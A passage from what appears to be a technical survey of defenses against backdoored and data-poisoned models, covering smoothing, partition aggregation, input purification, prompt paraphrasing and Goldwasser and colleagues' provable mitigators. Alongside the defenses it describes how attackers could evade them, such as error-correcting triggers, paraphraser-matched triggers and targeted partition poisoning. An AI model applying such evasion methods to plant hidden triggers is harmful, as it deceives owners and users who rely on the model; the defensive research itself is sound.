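Choudhary and colleagues do not prove that the backdoor persists, but they tested it by fine-tuning the models on 1% of the training data. After 20 passes, attack success was still at least 99% for the ConvNet and the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, it fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. They conclude that fine-tuning is unreliable on its own and call for more work on neutralization without detection.

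### An attacker who can only poison data

Every backdoor described so far in this section requires the attacker to choose the weights or the random numbers used in training, and a data poisoner controls neither. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether poisoned examples could still teach a model a trigger rule that only the attacker can work out.

Let V be the rule that identifies triggers, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger. The poisoner supplies m examples labelled according to V, and training on them produces a model that misbehaves on triggers. If the backdoor works on new inputs, anyone can compute V approximately by running the model and checking whether it misbehaves. So the training procedure has learned V from m examples, and a defender with m labelled examples of the same kind could run the same procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn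 V, then training on poisoned data cannot install a backdoor that V triggers.

The proof assumes that V reaches the model only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor. It does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker optimized using a secret key.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule was

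V(x) = 1 if (w·x mod 1024) ≥ 512

with w secret. In the easy version, w picks out one of the 16 positions. In the hard version, w is a list of 16 random numbers. The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with a fixed phrase, and the defender trained a copy of the original model on equally many labelled examples to say whether an input is a trigger. With 10,000 triggers in training, the accuracies on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%, were:

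| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's and defender's accuracies were also similar on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger. The attacker's ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

These results are about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The defender also starts with labelled triggers, which an owner facing an unknown backdoor does not have. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained labels without using the rule. A trigger-reconstruction tool proposed likely triggers, and Kaneko labelled each one a trigger if the backdoored model answered it with the fixed phrase. For triggers made of one or two strings that must all appear, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels, but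 most runs failed for ten strings. Both the tool and the labelling required knowing the fixed phrase in advance.

A defender who reconstructed a signature checker could block signed inputs but still could not create one. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a poisoner who installs a checker that the defender can learn. The failure on the hard rule, however, suggests that ordinary training would struggle to learn a rule as intricate as a signature check from examples.

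An attacker may not need the model to learn a general rule, though. On the hard rule, the models distinguished triggers from non-triggers they had seen in training with 82% to 87% accuracy, so they had memorized many of them. Kaneko counts this as a failed attack because new triggers do not work, but an attacker who keeps a list of the memorized triggers can still use them. A defender who has never seen any of them cannot reconstruct the list.

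## Adding noise to inputs and rewriting them

The treatments described so far change a model's weights. An owner can also try to block the trigger by adding random noise to each input or rewriting the input. Both approaches rely on the trigger being a detail that the model doesn't need for its ordinary tasks.

### Voting over noisy copies

Researchers developed randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a network even if nobody has planted a backdoor. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it guarantees. Given a classifier f and an image x, the owner proceeds as follows:

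1. Make many copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run f on all the copies.
3. Return the most common answer.

The smoothed classifier g therefore returns the class c that maximizes

Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose f gives the winning class to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer to x + δ for every change δ whose length ‖δ‖ is less than

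R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so f cannot treat them very differently. In the worst case, f separates A from B with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even then, the share of the new cloud that f assigns to A is

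Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For a change of length 0.3, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%, so A still wins the vote. At length 0.64, the share falls to one half, and A is no longer guaranteed to win.

This argument assumes nothing about f, so it holds even for a network from a malicious supplier. It also applies when the received image already contains a trigger. If g gives the same answer everywhere within a radius of 0.64 around the received image, and the trigger changed the original by less than that, then g would have given the original the same answer.

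### What a radius of 0.64 covers

Cohen and colleagues measure pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 of the 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 16 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 5 levels in each of 1,000. This includes some very faint patterns, but not a patch that turns nine pixels from black to white, which is a change of length at least 3. Sunglasses pasted over a face change the image far more.

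More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column counts images that the smoothed network classified correctly with a radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Radius | σ | Accuracy | Correct with this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
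| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Against small patches, it helps to hide pixels instead of adding noise to them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes an earlier method by Levine and Feizi that blanks out random pixels and takes a vote. Its guarantee covers any change to a limited number of pixels. For the median ImageNet photograph the limit is 16 pixels, which would cover the nine-pixel patch, though few attackers need to use such a small patch in a full-size photograph.

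Smoothing also takes time, because the owner has to estimate p_A and p_B by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to compute a radius, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. An answer without a radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies the vote was too close to call for 12% of the photographs, and the procedure gave no answer. An attacker could cause more such failures.

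The network must also work on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues added noise during training because a network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy ones. The owner of a delivered network would have to train it further with noise or ask the supplier to do so. A malicious supplier would learn from that request roughly what σ to expect.

### Averaging the answers of an untrusted model

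In the 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues apply smoothing to a model h that nobody trusts. They call this evaluation-time immunization, because the owner does it each time the model runs. Their version is for models that output a number between −1 and 1, such as a loan score. The owner replaces h(x) with its average over noisy inputs:

h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)], where t ~ N(0, σ²I)

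Their theorem limits how much a change to the input can move this average:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖

It also limits how much accuracy the averaging costs:

error(h̃) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d

The error is the average distance from the correct answer, d is the number of values in the input, and L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. The accuracy bound assumes that L is finite and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. The owner doesn't have to rely on these assumptions, because they can easily measure the accuracy of h̃ on clean examples.

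The limit on movement needs no assumptions about h, so it applies even to undetectable backdoors. For example, noise can disable a signature backdoor by spoiling the signature. But the limit is useful only with enough noise. Since e√2 is about 3.84, keeping a trigger from moving the score by more than 0.25 requires a σ at least 15.4 times the trigger's length.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which L is at most d^(−3/4), the original error is ε and σ = εd^(1/4). The error then at most triples, and no trigger shorter than εd^(1/4)/15.4 moves the score by more than 0.25. This length grows very slowly with d. If ε is 0.1 and the input consists of zeros and ones, the guarantee covers a single flipped entry only when the input has more than about 560 million entries. In practice, averaging may protect smaller models much better than the theorem guarantees.

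The method is efficient in theory because the number of noisy copies it needs does not depend on the size of the input. But getting within 0.01 of the true average with 99% probability takes about 106,000 copies by the paper's formula. Allowing an error of 0.1 reduces this to about 1,060.

The main weakness is that the owner must know an upper limit on the trigger's size to choose σ. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can also rebuild the signature backdoor with an error-correcting code, whose redundancy keeps the signature readable despite the noise as long as the trigger is much larger than σ. In the extreme case, noise strong enough to break the backdoor would also make the model useless on clean inputs.

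They suggest that the owner should be able to detect larger triggers by other means. That is plausible for photographs, where a person might notice a large patch, but less so for a loan application, because nobody knows what an honest applicant would have written in the same fields.

### Corrupting a whole neighborhood

Smoothing gives the right answer only if f is right about most points near the input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and colleagues object that an attacker who trains the model can choose an input x* and make the model give the same wrong answer to x* and everything near it. All the noisy copies of x* then get that wrong answer, so the vote returns it too. Almost no ordinary inputs fall in this neighborhood, so the model's accuracy does not noticeably drop.

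One of their examples is a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The supplier keeps a secret list of people whose filings the model always approves. Adding a little noise to the figures in one of these filings would not help if the supplier had set up the model to approve every similar filing from that person.

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee still holds here, but it applies to the wrong answer. If σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, their procedure reports a radius of about 1.9, three times the radius in the earlier example. A large radius is therefore not evidence that the answer is correct.

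The objection is decisive when the attacker targets particular inputs, but not in every case. If an attacker wants a trigger that works on all inputs and is much smaller than σ, noisy copies of a triggered input look almost the same as noisy copies of the original. The attacker then can't corrupt the answers for triggered inputs without also corrupting them for clean ones, which the owner would notice as a loss of accuracy in the smoothed model. This attacker needs a larger trigger, which a supplier could train the model to recognize through the noise.

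Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning the training data, even if an honest party trains the model. Their own defense queries the model far from the input x* to avoid the corrupted region around it, but this works only for certain kinds of task.

### Adding noise to the training data

An owner who controls the training can get a different kind of guarantee, a limit on the effect poisoned data could have had on the model's answer. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats training and prediction as a single function and adds noise to both the training data and the test image. Its experiments on part of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, showed that such guarantees are possible but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

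Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, turned this idea into a training procedure:

1. Make N copies of the training set and add fresh Gaussian noise to every image in each copy.
2. Train a separate network on each copy.
3. Run all N networks on the test image and take a vote.

Each network also adds its own fixed noise to the test image, so that the image resembles the ones it saw in training. If the attacker added a pattern δ to r training images, the pattern cannot have changed the vote as long as

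‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r))(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This is the radius from randomized smoothing divided by √r. With the same numbers as before, a pattern in one training image can have a length of up to 0.64, but a pattern in 100 images can have a length of only up to 0.064, which is enough to change one pixel in each image by 16 brightness levels.

The guarantee compares two ensembles on the same test image, which contains the trigger. One ensemble was trained with the pattern in its training images and the other without it. The labels are the same in both training sets, so the guarantee does not cover false labels. In the sunglasses attack, for example, removing the sunglasses from the 57 added pictures would still leave them labeled with the wrong name.

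Levine and Feizi, who propose a competing method, also point out that the guarantees are small. On a task with 13,007 training images of two digits, the largest guarantee that Weber and colleagues had reported allowed a total change equivalent to two pixels across the whole training set. Weber and colleagues list the computation needed to train many networks as a limitation. They avoid it for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input based on the most similar training examples, because they can compute the vote exactly.

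### Splitting the training data

Levine and Feizi's own method, deep partition aggregation, limits the number of poisoned examples instead of the size of the changes:

1. Use a fixed rule, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, to assign each training example to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate network on each group.
3. Run all k networks on the test image and take a vote.

A poisoned example enters only one group, so it can change only one vote. Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c. The answer stays the same after any

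ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions of training examples. The outer brackets mean rounding down. The term 1[c′ < c] adds one vote if class c′ comes before c in the list of classes, because ties go to the earlier class.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 32 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 4 for other classes. A poisoned example can turn one cat vote into a dog vote, which reduces cat's lead of 18 by two. If cat comes before dog in the list of classes, cat wins ties, so ρ = 18/2 = 9. Nine poisoned examples could produce a 23–23 tie, and the prediction would still be cat. If dog comes first, ρ is 8. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) expresses the same limit in vote shares. With k networks, one example reduces the lead by at most 2/k. Here the lead is 0.36 and the reduction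 is at most 0.04. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so a ρ of 9 protects against four altered examples.

The guarantee holds whatever the trigger looks like, whether it is a pair of sunglasses or a faint pattern. Its one condition, stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), is that the trigger must not fool the networks when they are trained on clean data.

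The table shows how many insertions or deletions Levine and Feizi's method could tolerate while still guaranteeing the correct answer for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Groups | Clean accuracy | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

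The guarantee can never exceed k/2, so tolerating many poisoned examples requires many groups, which leaves less data for each network. With 50 groups, the individual CIFAR-10 networks averaged only 56% accuracy.

This makes the method impractical for large language models. A guarantee against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would require splitting the text into at least 500 groups and training a separate language model on each, with about 0.2% of the text. Fewer groups might help, but without a guarantee. If an owner split the text among five models, each would receive about 50 of the 250 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to implant a backdoor in their experiments. But an attacker who knew the rule for assigning documents could direct 250 to each of three groups and control the majority vote with 750 documents.

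Neither partition aggregation nor RAB can certify a model that an untrusted party trained. Their proofs assume that an honest party split the data or added the noise, and then trained the networks. A supplier who delivers 50 networks can put the same backdoor in all of them, and all 50 would then vote for the same wrong answer on a triggered image.

### Redrawing images

An owner who did not control the training can still rewrite each image before the classifier receives it. One way is to use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to produce pictures by removing noise step by step. The owner adds enough noise to obscure a possible trigger, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. The result should look like the original, but with its fine details redrawn. Unlike in randomized smoothing, the classifier doesn't have to work on noisy images.

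Another method covers parts of the image and has a generator fill them in from their surroundings. Covering every part in turn would damage the image, so Sun and colleagues' *Mask and Restore* estimates where a trigger might be.

The generator must come from a source the owner trusts, since it could contain a backdoor of its own. It also adds computation to every query, and diffusion models are slow because they remove noise in many steps. Choosing the amount of noise or masking involves the same compromise as choosing σ. A small patch in a corner may disappear with little damage to the rest of the picture, while a faint pattern over the whole image may remain unless the generator redraws nearly everything.

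Sunglasses are even harder to remove. A generator trained on photographs of people should reproduce them as part of the picture, because many of those photographs include them. If the owner covers half of a pair, the generator will probably complete it from the other half. Covering the whole pair might remove it, but a treatment that removed every object of that size would also remove features that the face recognizer needs.

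### Filtering features inside the network

Purification can also take place inside the network. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Polarizer*, insert one small layer into an image classifier and leave all the original weights unchanged. The new layer mixes and rescales the features that the preceding layer has extracted. At first it passes everything through unchanged. Training on clean images then repeats two steps:

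1. For each image x with label y, find the wrong class y′ that the network considers most likely, and compute a small change δ that pushes the image toward y′.
2. Adjust the new layer so that the network assigns both x and x + δ to class y.

The training objective for each image is

λ₁L(x, y) − λ₂ log(1 − s(x + δ)) + λ₃B(x + δ, y)

where s is the probability that the network gives to y′. L is the ordinary error on the clean image, and B penalizes the network for giving the altered image's true class a low probability or any other class a high one. The three λs set how much each term matters. Unlike I-BAU, the method computes a separate δ and y′ for every image. It therefore doesn't need to assume that the backdoor has a single target class.

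Zhu and colleagues tested it against eight backdoors, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives their averages.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.95% | 95.17% | 56.47% | 89.90% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.51% | 15.49% | 49.02% | 23.53% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.75% | 23.00% | 42.64% | 15.87% |
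| I-BAU | 88.95% | 6.11% | 52.79% | 69.09% |
| Neural Polarizer | 90.75% | 1.62% | 50.54% | 2.17% |

Training the layer took 55 seconds on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1,169 seconds for fine-pruning. After training, the network runs only one extra layer, which takes far less computation than voting over noisy copies or redrawing the image.

The method also worked with only 50 clean images, reducing the success rates of the three backdoors tested to between 0.2% and 10.8%. I-BAU left two of them working more than 98% of the time and reduced accuracy to 70% or less. This supports Chai and Chen's finding that I-BAU needs more clean data than its inventors reported, although Zhu and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. But when the attacker had poisoned 40% of the training data, a blended pattern still succeeded 25% of the time after the defense.

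Zhu and colleagues also tested the defense against an attacker who prepares for it by training the backdoored network to resist small changes to its input. The attack still succeeded only 3.9% to 5.2% of the time. A supplier could prepare more thoroughly by repeatedly training a filter layer of the same kind and adjusting the backdoor until it gets through, but the experiments did not include this attack.

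They also did not include a backdoor like Cao and colleagues' path of inactive neurons. The filter would learn to block such a path only if a clean or slightly altered image happened to activate it.

None of the eight triggers was an ordinary object in the scene. The filter might block the features of sunglasses if the changes δ resembled them, but a face recognizer may also need those features to recognize people wearing sunglasses. Even when the filter works, deleting the extra layer restores the backdoor.

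### Paraphrasing and translating prompts

Gaussian noise makes little sense for words, but an owner can randomly delete or replace some of them in several copies of the input and take a vote among the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues note that versions of their 2022 theorem hold for discrete inputs, with distance measured as the number of changed entries. The trigger's size still has to be limited, and many random changes may alter the prompt's meaning.

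Rewriting the prompt is less destructive. The owner can ask a trusted language model to paraphrase it, or translate it into another language and back. Either method could remove the triggers described at the start. A paraphrase might turn "pls" into "please" and Gen-Z slang into standard English. A paraphraser might also drop "Quartz ledger:" because it has no connection to the question that follows, though a careful translator would probably keep some version of it.

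Paraphrasing requires an extra run of a language model for every prompt, and translating the prompt into another language and back requires two. Rewriting can also do harm when the exact wording matters, as in computer code, quotations, names and numbers. An owner can exempt these from rewriting, but an attacker can then put the trigger in them.

A trigger that is part of the prompt's meaning survives even a perfect paraphrase. Let r(x) be the rewritten prompt, and let V(x) be 1 if prompt x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If V depends only on the meaning of the prompt and r preserves that meaning, then

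V(r(x)) = V(x)

for every prompt. Suppose a backdoor makes a model give bad advice whenever the prompt mentions a certain year. Someone who asks about that year's tax rules needs an answer about that year, so the paraphrase has to keep it. The same is true of a backdoor that responds to a topic, such as a particular company or medicine. The owner could delete all years from prompts, but this would make many questions impossible to answer and would protect only against triggers that are years.

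An attacker who knows which paraphraser the owner uses could choose wording it tends to produce as the trigger. The model would then behave normally when tested alone and misbehave once the owner started paraphrasing its inputs. Testing the model and paraphraser together would reveal this if the trigger were common in paraphrased prompts, but would probably miss a backdoor that also required a rare topic.

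## Removal with a mathematical guarantee

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues calculate the answer for an input from the model's responses to random inputs elsewhere, rather than to nearby ones. For some tasks, they prove that the result is safe whatever backdoor the supplier planted, even an undetectable one. The approach works only if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, so that the answers to other inputs determine the one the owner needs.

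### A program that corrects its own errors

The idea goes back to research from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u between 0 and n − 1 and computes

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

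The random number cancels because (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. Each of the three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 45%. The result is therefore right at least 55% of the time. A majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right, and the user doesn't need to know where P goes wrong. With 2,000 repetitions, the vote fails less than once in 20,000 times.

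This works only because the errors fall at random. The last call always adds two numbers whose sum is x + y, whatever u is, so an attacker can target sums of 500 by making P wrong on every pair that adds up to 500. If n is 1,000, P is still right on 99.9% of all additions, but when x + y is 500, every repetition ends with a call that P gets wrong.

The errors in a backdoored model are deliberate, as in this attack. A defense therefore has to choose queries that each look, on their own, like an ordinary random input, whichever input the attacker wants to spoil. To corrupt many of the queries, the attacker would then have to corrupt many ordinary inputs, which would lower the model's accuracy.

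### What counts as a safe model

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly. Many models can reach, say, 99% accuracy on a task, and a malicious supplier picks one whose errors serve the supplier's purpose. The definition does not mention triggers, so it also covers the secret list in the tax-filing example.

A mitigator is an algorithm that queries the suspect model f and returns a clean model g, or a clean answer for one input. To define "clean", the researchers fix a distribution of acceptable models that depends on the task but not on f. They call it the canonical distribution. It could be, for example, the range of models that the owner would get from honest training. A mitigator is secure if, for every f with an error rate of at most ε₀,

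distance(G, G_ideal) ≤ μ(s) and Pr[error(g) > ε₁] ≤ μ(s)

Here G is the distribution of the mitigator's output, which varies because the mitigator uses randomness, and G_ideal is the canonical distribution. The owner can raise s, but this takes more computation. As s grows, μ(s) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/s.

In the strictest version, the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For example, if a canonical model would approve a particular fraudulent tax filing 3% of the time, the mitigator's output approves it at most 3% + μ(s) of the time, whatever the supplier did to f.

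The output can still be wrong, since canonical models also make mistakes and adversarial examples may fool them. The guarantee is that the supplier has almost no influence over which mistakes the output makes. The reasoning is similar to that of differential privacy, which protects personal data by making the result of an analysis nearly the same whether or not it includes a given person's data.

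An owner could meet this definition by discarding f and training a new model, so a mitigator is useful only if it takes fewer resources than that. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a local mitigator produces the clean model's answer to a single input. Local mitigation can take far fewer resources, but the owner has to repeat it for every input.

The guarantee holds only if the suspect model is accurate and the correct labels depend on the inputs in a way that has a known structure. The owner can check accuracy on fresh labelled examples, but usually has to assume the structure, although tests exist for some structures. Unlike the assumptions behind pruning, this assumption is not about the backdoor, and a supplier cannot change how the correct labels depend on the inputs. The guarantee does not hold if the owner is wrong about the structure or if an attacker can tamper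 with the fresh examples.

### Finding the parts of a rule that matter

The global mitigator is for models whose inputs are strings of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Consider a lender whose rule depends on two of the bits. It approves a loan (+1) if the applicant has a steady income (x₁ = +1) or owns a house (x₂ = +1), and otherwise refuses it (−1). As a formula, the rule is

h(x) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

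Any function of such bits is a sum of products like these, with one coefficient for each set S of bits. This is called its Fourier expansion. The coefficient for S is

the average of f(x) · (the product of x_i for all i in S) over all inputs x

In the lender's rule, four coefficients have size ½ and all the others are zero. Each coefficient is an average over all inputs, so a supplier who changes the model's answers on only a few inputs cannot change any coefficient much.

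The mitigator uses this fact as follows:

1. Query the suspect model to list the sets with large coefficients. For this rule, the list must include every set whose coefficient has a size of at least 1/3 and none whose coefficient is smaller than 1/4.
2. Stop using the suspect model. Estimate the coefficient of each listed set from fresh labelled examples, by averaging the correct label times the product of the bits in the set.
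3. Add up the products with their new coefficients, and answer +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum.

With n bits, there are 2ⁿ sets, too many to check individually. The first step uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, discards groups whose sum is too small, and splits the rest into smaller groups. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 16 can have a size of 1/4 or more.

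The suspect model affects the result only through the list of sets. For any sufficiently accurate model the supplier might deliver, that list almost certainly contains exactly the four sets in the lender's rule. When it does, the clean model depends only on those four sets and the fresh examples, so a backdoor in the suspect model cannot carry over to it.

The theorem for yes-or-no models requires the suspect model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)², where τ is the size of the smallest non-zero coefficient. For the lender's rule this is (0.5/12)², or about 0.17%, so a model with 99% accuracy would not qualify. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets the limit, the owner would need to test it on about 1,730 fresh examples without a single error.

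This limit appears stricter than the method requires. The proof allows each coefficient to shift by up to 4√ε₀, a bound designed for models that can output any number between −1 and 1. A tighter bound holds for yes-or-no models. The suspect model and the true rule each disagree with the correct labels on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs, so they disagree with each other on at most a fraction 2ε₀. Each disagreement changes the output by 2, so no coefficient shifts by more than 4ε₀. The first step works as long as the shift is at most τ/3, which allows an error rate of up to τ/12, or 4.2% for the lender.

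A rule that depends on two bits is easy to learn without the suspect model, because the owner can try every pair of bits on fresh data. The method helps much more when the rule depends on about log₂ n of the n input bits. If ten of 1,024 input bits matter, there are about 3.3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm can learn all such rules from random examples in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The mitigator can learn them that quickly because it may also query the suspect model.

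But these rules require more accuracy. The smallest coefficient can be 1/512, and the theorem then tolerates about one error in 38 million inputs. With the better bound for yes-or-no models, the limit is one error in 6,144 inputs, which still requires more than 99.98% accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that all combinations of bits are equally likely. This isn't true of real loan applications, where income, age and home ownership are related.

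### Extrapolating from distant points

The local mitigators are for models that output a number, such as a risk score. Suppose the correct score is close to a linear function of n numbers,

h(x) = w·x + b

and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region such as a ball. The attacker chooses an input x* and may have corrupted the model there and everywhere nearby.

If b is zero, the owner could try to copy the addition program by computing f(u) + f(x* − u) for a random u. But x* − u may lie outside the region, where the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs is no evidence that its answers are correct. Even when x* − u lies inside the region, its distribution depends on x*, so the attacker can predict where it is likely to fall.

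Goldwasser and colleagues use two points on a line through x* instead:

1. Pick a random point x in the region. Draw the line from x* through x to the edge of the region, and call its length t.
2. Pick a second point x′ on this line at a distance r′ from x*, with probability density n(r′)ⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ.
3. Let r be the distance from x* to x. Draw a straight line through the model's two answers and extend it back to x*:

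estimate = (r f(x′) − r′ f(x)) / (r − r′)

4. Discard the estimate if the two points are too close together, repeat with new points, and return the median.

The density in step 2 makes x′ as likely as x to fall in any given part of the region. If x′ were instead picked uniformly along the line, and x* were the center of a ball, half of the points would lie within half the radius, where only 2⁻ⁿ of the ball's volume is. An attacker could corrupt that whole inner ball without visibly reducing accuracy, and half of the queries would land there.

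The mitigator has to take the median of its estimates because the model may be wrong by any amount on up to 1% of inputs. A single estimate of a billion would ruin an average but barely change the median. To get within δ of the correct score, the mitigator uses 320s pairs of points and fails with a probability of at most 4e⁻ˢ. With s = 10, that is 6,400 queries and a failure rate below 0.02%, however many dimensions the input has.

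The accuracy requirement on the remaining 99% of inputs is harder to satisfy, because the model's score must be within δ/20n of the correct score. For n = 1,000 dimensions and a final error of δ = 1, the score must be within 1/20,000.

This is because nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 1,000 dimensions, half of it is in the outer 0.07% of the radius. If x* is the center and the radius is 1, x and x′ are both almost 1 away from x* but typically only about 0.001 away from each other. Extending a line a thousand times farther than the distance between its two known points magnifies small errors about a thousandfold.

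The final answer is within δ of the correct one, but the attacker can use this magnification to fully control where it falls within that range. If a lender approves every score above a fixed threshold, the attacker can therefore still decide the borderline cases.

Rounding can limit this influence. The owner adds a random offset to the answer and rounds it down to a multiple of βδ, for some chosen β. Two answers less than δ apart then usually round to the same number, so the attacker can change the distribution of the result by at most about 1/β. With β = 20, that limit is about 5%, but the error can grow to 21δ.

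Goldwasser and colleagues also give an improved mitigator that uses fresh labelled examples to estimate and subtract the attacker's bias. It assumes that any noise in the correct labels is symmetric and not malicious. Its answers are right on average for every input, and its error grows more slowly with the number of dimensions. The proof bounds the chance of a larger error by 4·exp(−(ln s)²/1152), where s is now the number of examples. This bound drops below 1 only when s exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁷, so it guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes, though the method may do better in practice.

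The basic linear mitigator is most useful when labels are expensive. Fitting a linear function of 1,000 numbers from scratch takes at least 1,001 labelled examples but very little computing time, so an owner with plenty of labelled data has little reason to use the mitigator instead. The mitigator needs labels only to check the model's accuracy. If about 300 labelled examples show no large error, the owner can be 95% confident that such errors affect at most 1% of inputs. The check stays the same size as the number of dimensions grows, so the mitigator saves more labels on larger problems.

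### Curved relationships

The same approach works if the correct score is close to a polynomial of degree d, such as a quadratic. Along any line through x*, that polynomial reduces to a polynomial in one variable, which d + 1 points determine. The mitigator picks d + 1 points on one such line, each equally likely to fall anywhere in the region, and calculates the polynomial's value at x*. It repeats this s times and takes the median.

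The number of queries is only s(d + 1), but the magnification of errors becomes extreme. To get within δ₁ at x*, the model must be within

δ₀ = δ₁ / (4(80nd²)ᵈ)

on most inputs. For a quadratic in 1,000 dimensions and a final error of 1, δ₀ is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹². A network that computes with ordinary 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, could not be that precise unless its outputs were tiny.

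A better algorithm could not avoid this problem entirely. Consider two possible rules on a ball of radius 1,

h₀(x) = 0 and h₁(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2)

At the center, h₀ is 0 and h₁ is 1. But almost all points are near the surface, where h₁ is also close to 0. With d = 4 and 1,000 dimensions, the two rules differ by 0.001 or more on only about one in 7 million points. If the suspect model always outputs 0, it is accurate under either rule, and querying it cannot reveal which value is right at the center. Goldwasser and colleagues use this example to show that any method of recovering the true value this way must magnify errors by a factor that grows like n raised to a power proportional to d.

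### Why the labels need structure

A mitigator that worked for every task would be more useful than one for linear functions or rules about a few bits. But a theorem Feldman proved in 2009 implies that it would need at least as many resources as training a new model.

To see why, suppose the supplier is honest and f always gives the correct label. A mitigator is then an algorithm that learns the task from random examples and from queries for correct labels. Feldman showed that if such an algorithm works for every distribution of inputs, the queries are unnecessary. The owner can collect a large enough sample of labelled examples and run the algorithm as if that sample were the entire population, answering each query from the labels in the sample instead of asking f. The owner thus trains a new model without the supplier's, using about the same resources.

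The argument fails if the algorithm only has to work for uniformly distributed inputs, because a finite sample of them is very different from the whole range of possible inputs. This is why the Fourier and linear mitigators assume a uniform distribution and can save work.

Even with uniform inputs, mitigation requires the labels to follow some pattern. Suppose the label of each of the 2ⁿ inputs is set by a separate coin toss. One input's label then gives no information about any other's, so a mitigator can do no better than remember the labels it has seen and guess the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a mitigator with k examples and q queries does no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) examples. This bound counts queries and labelled examples equally, although queries are usually much easier for an owner to obtain.

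These limits apply to mitigators that only query the model. A separate line of research examines whether a defender who can also read the weights has enough information to overcome these limits.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has a full description of the model and one particular input, and must decide whether that input activates a backdoor. They define the problem as a game about a class of functions that output 0 or 1:

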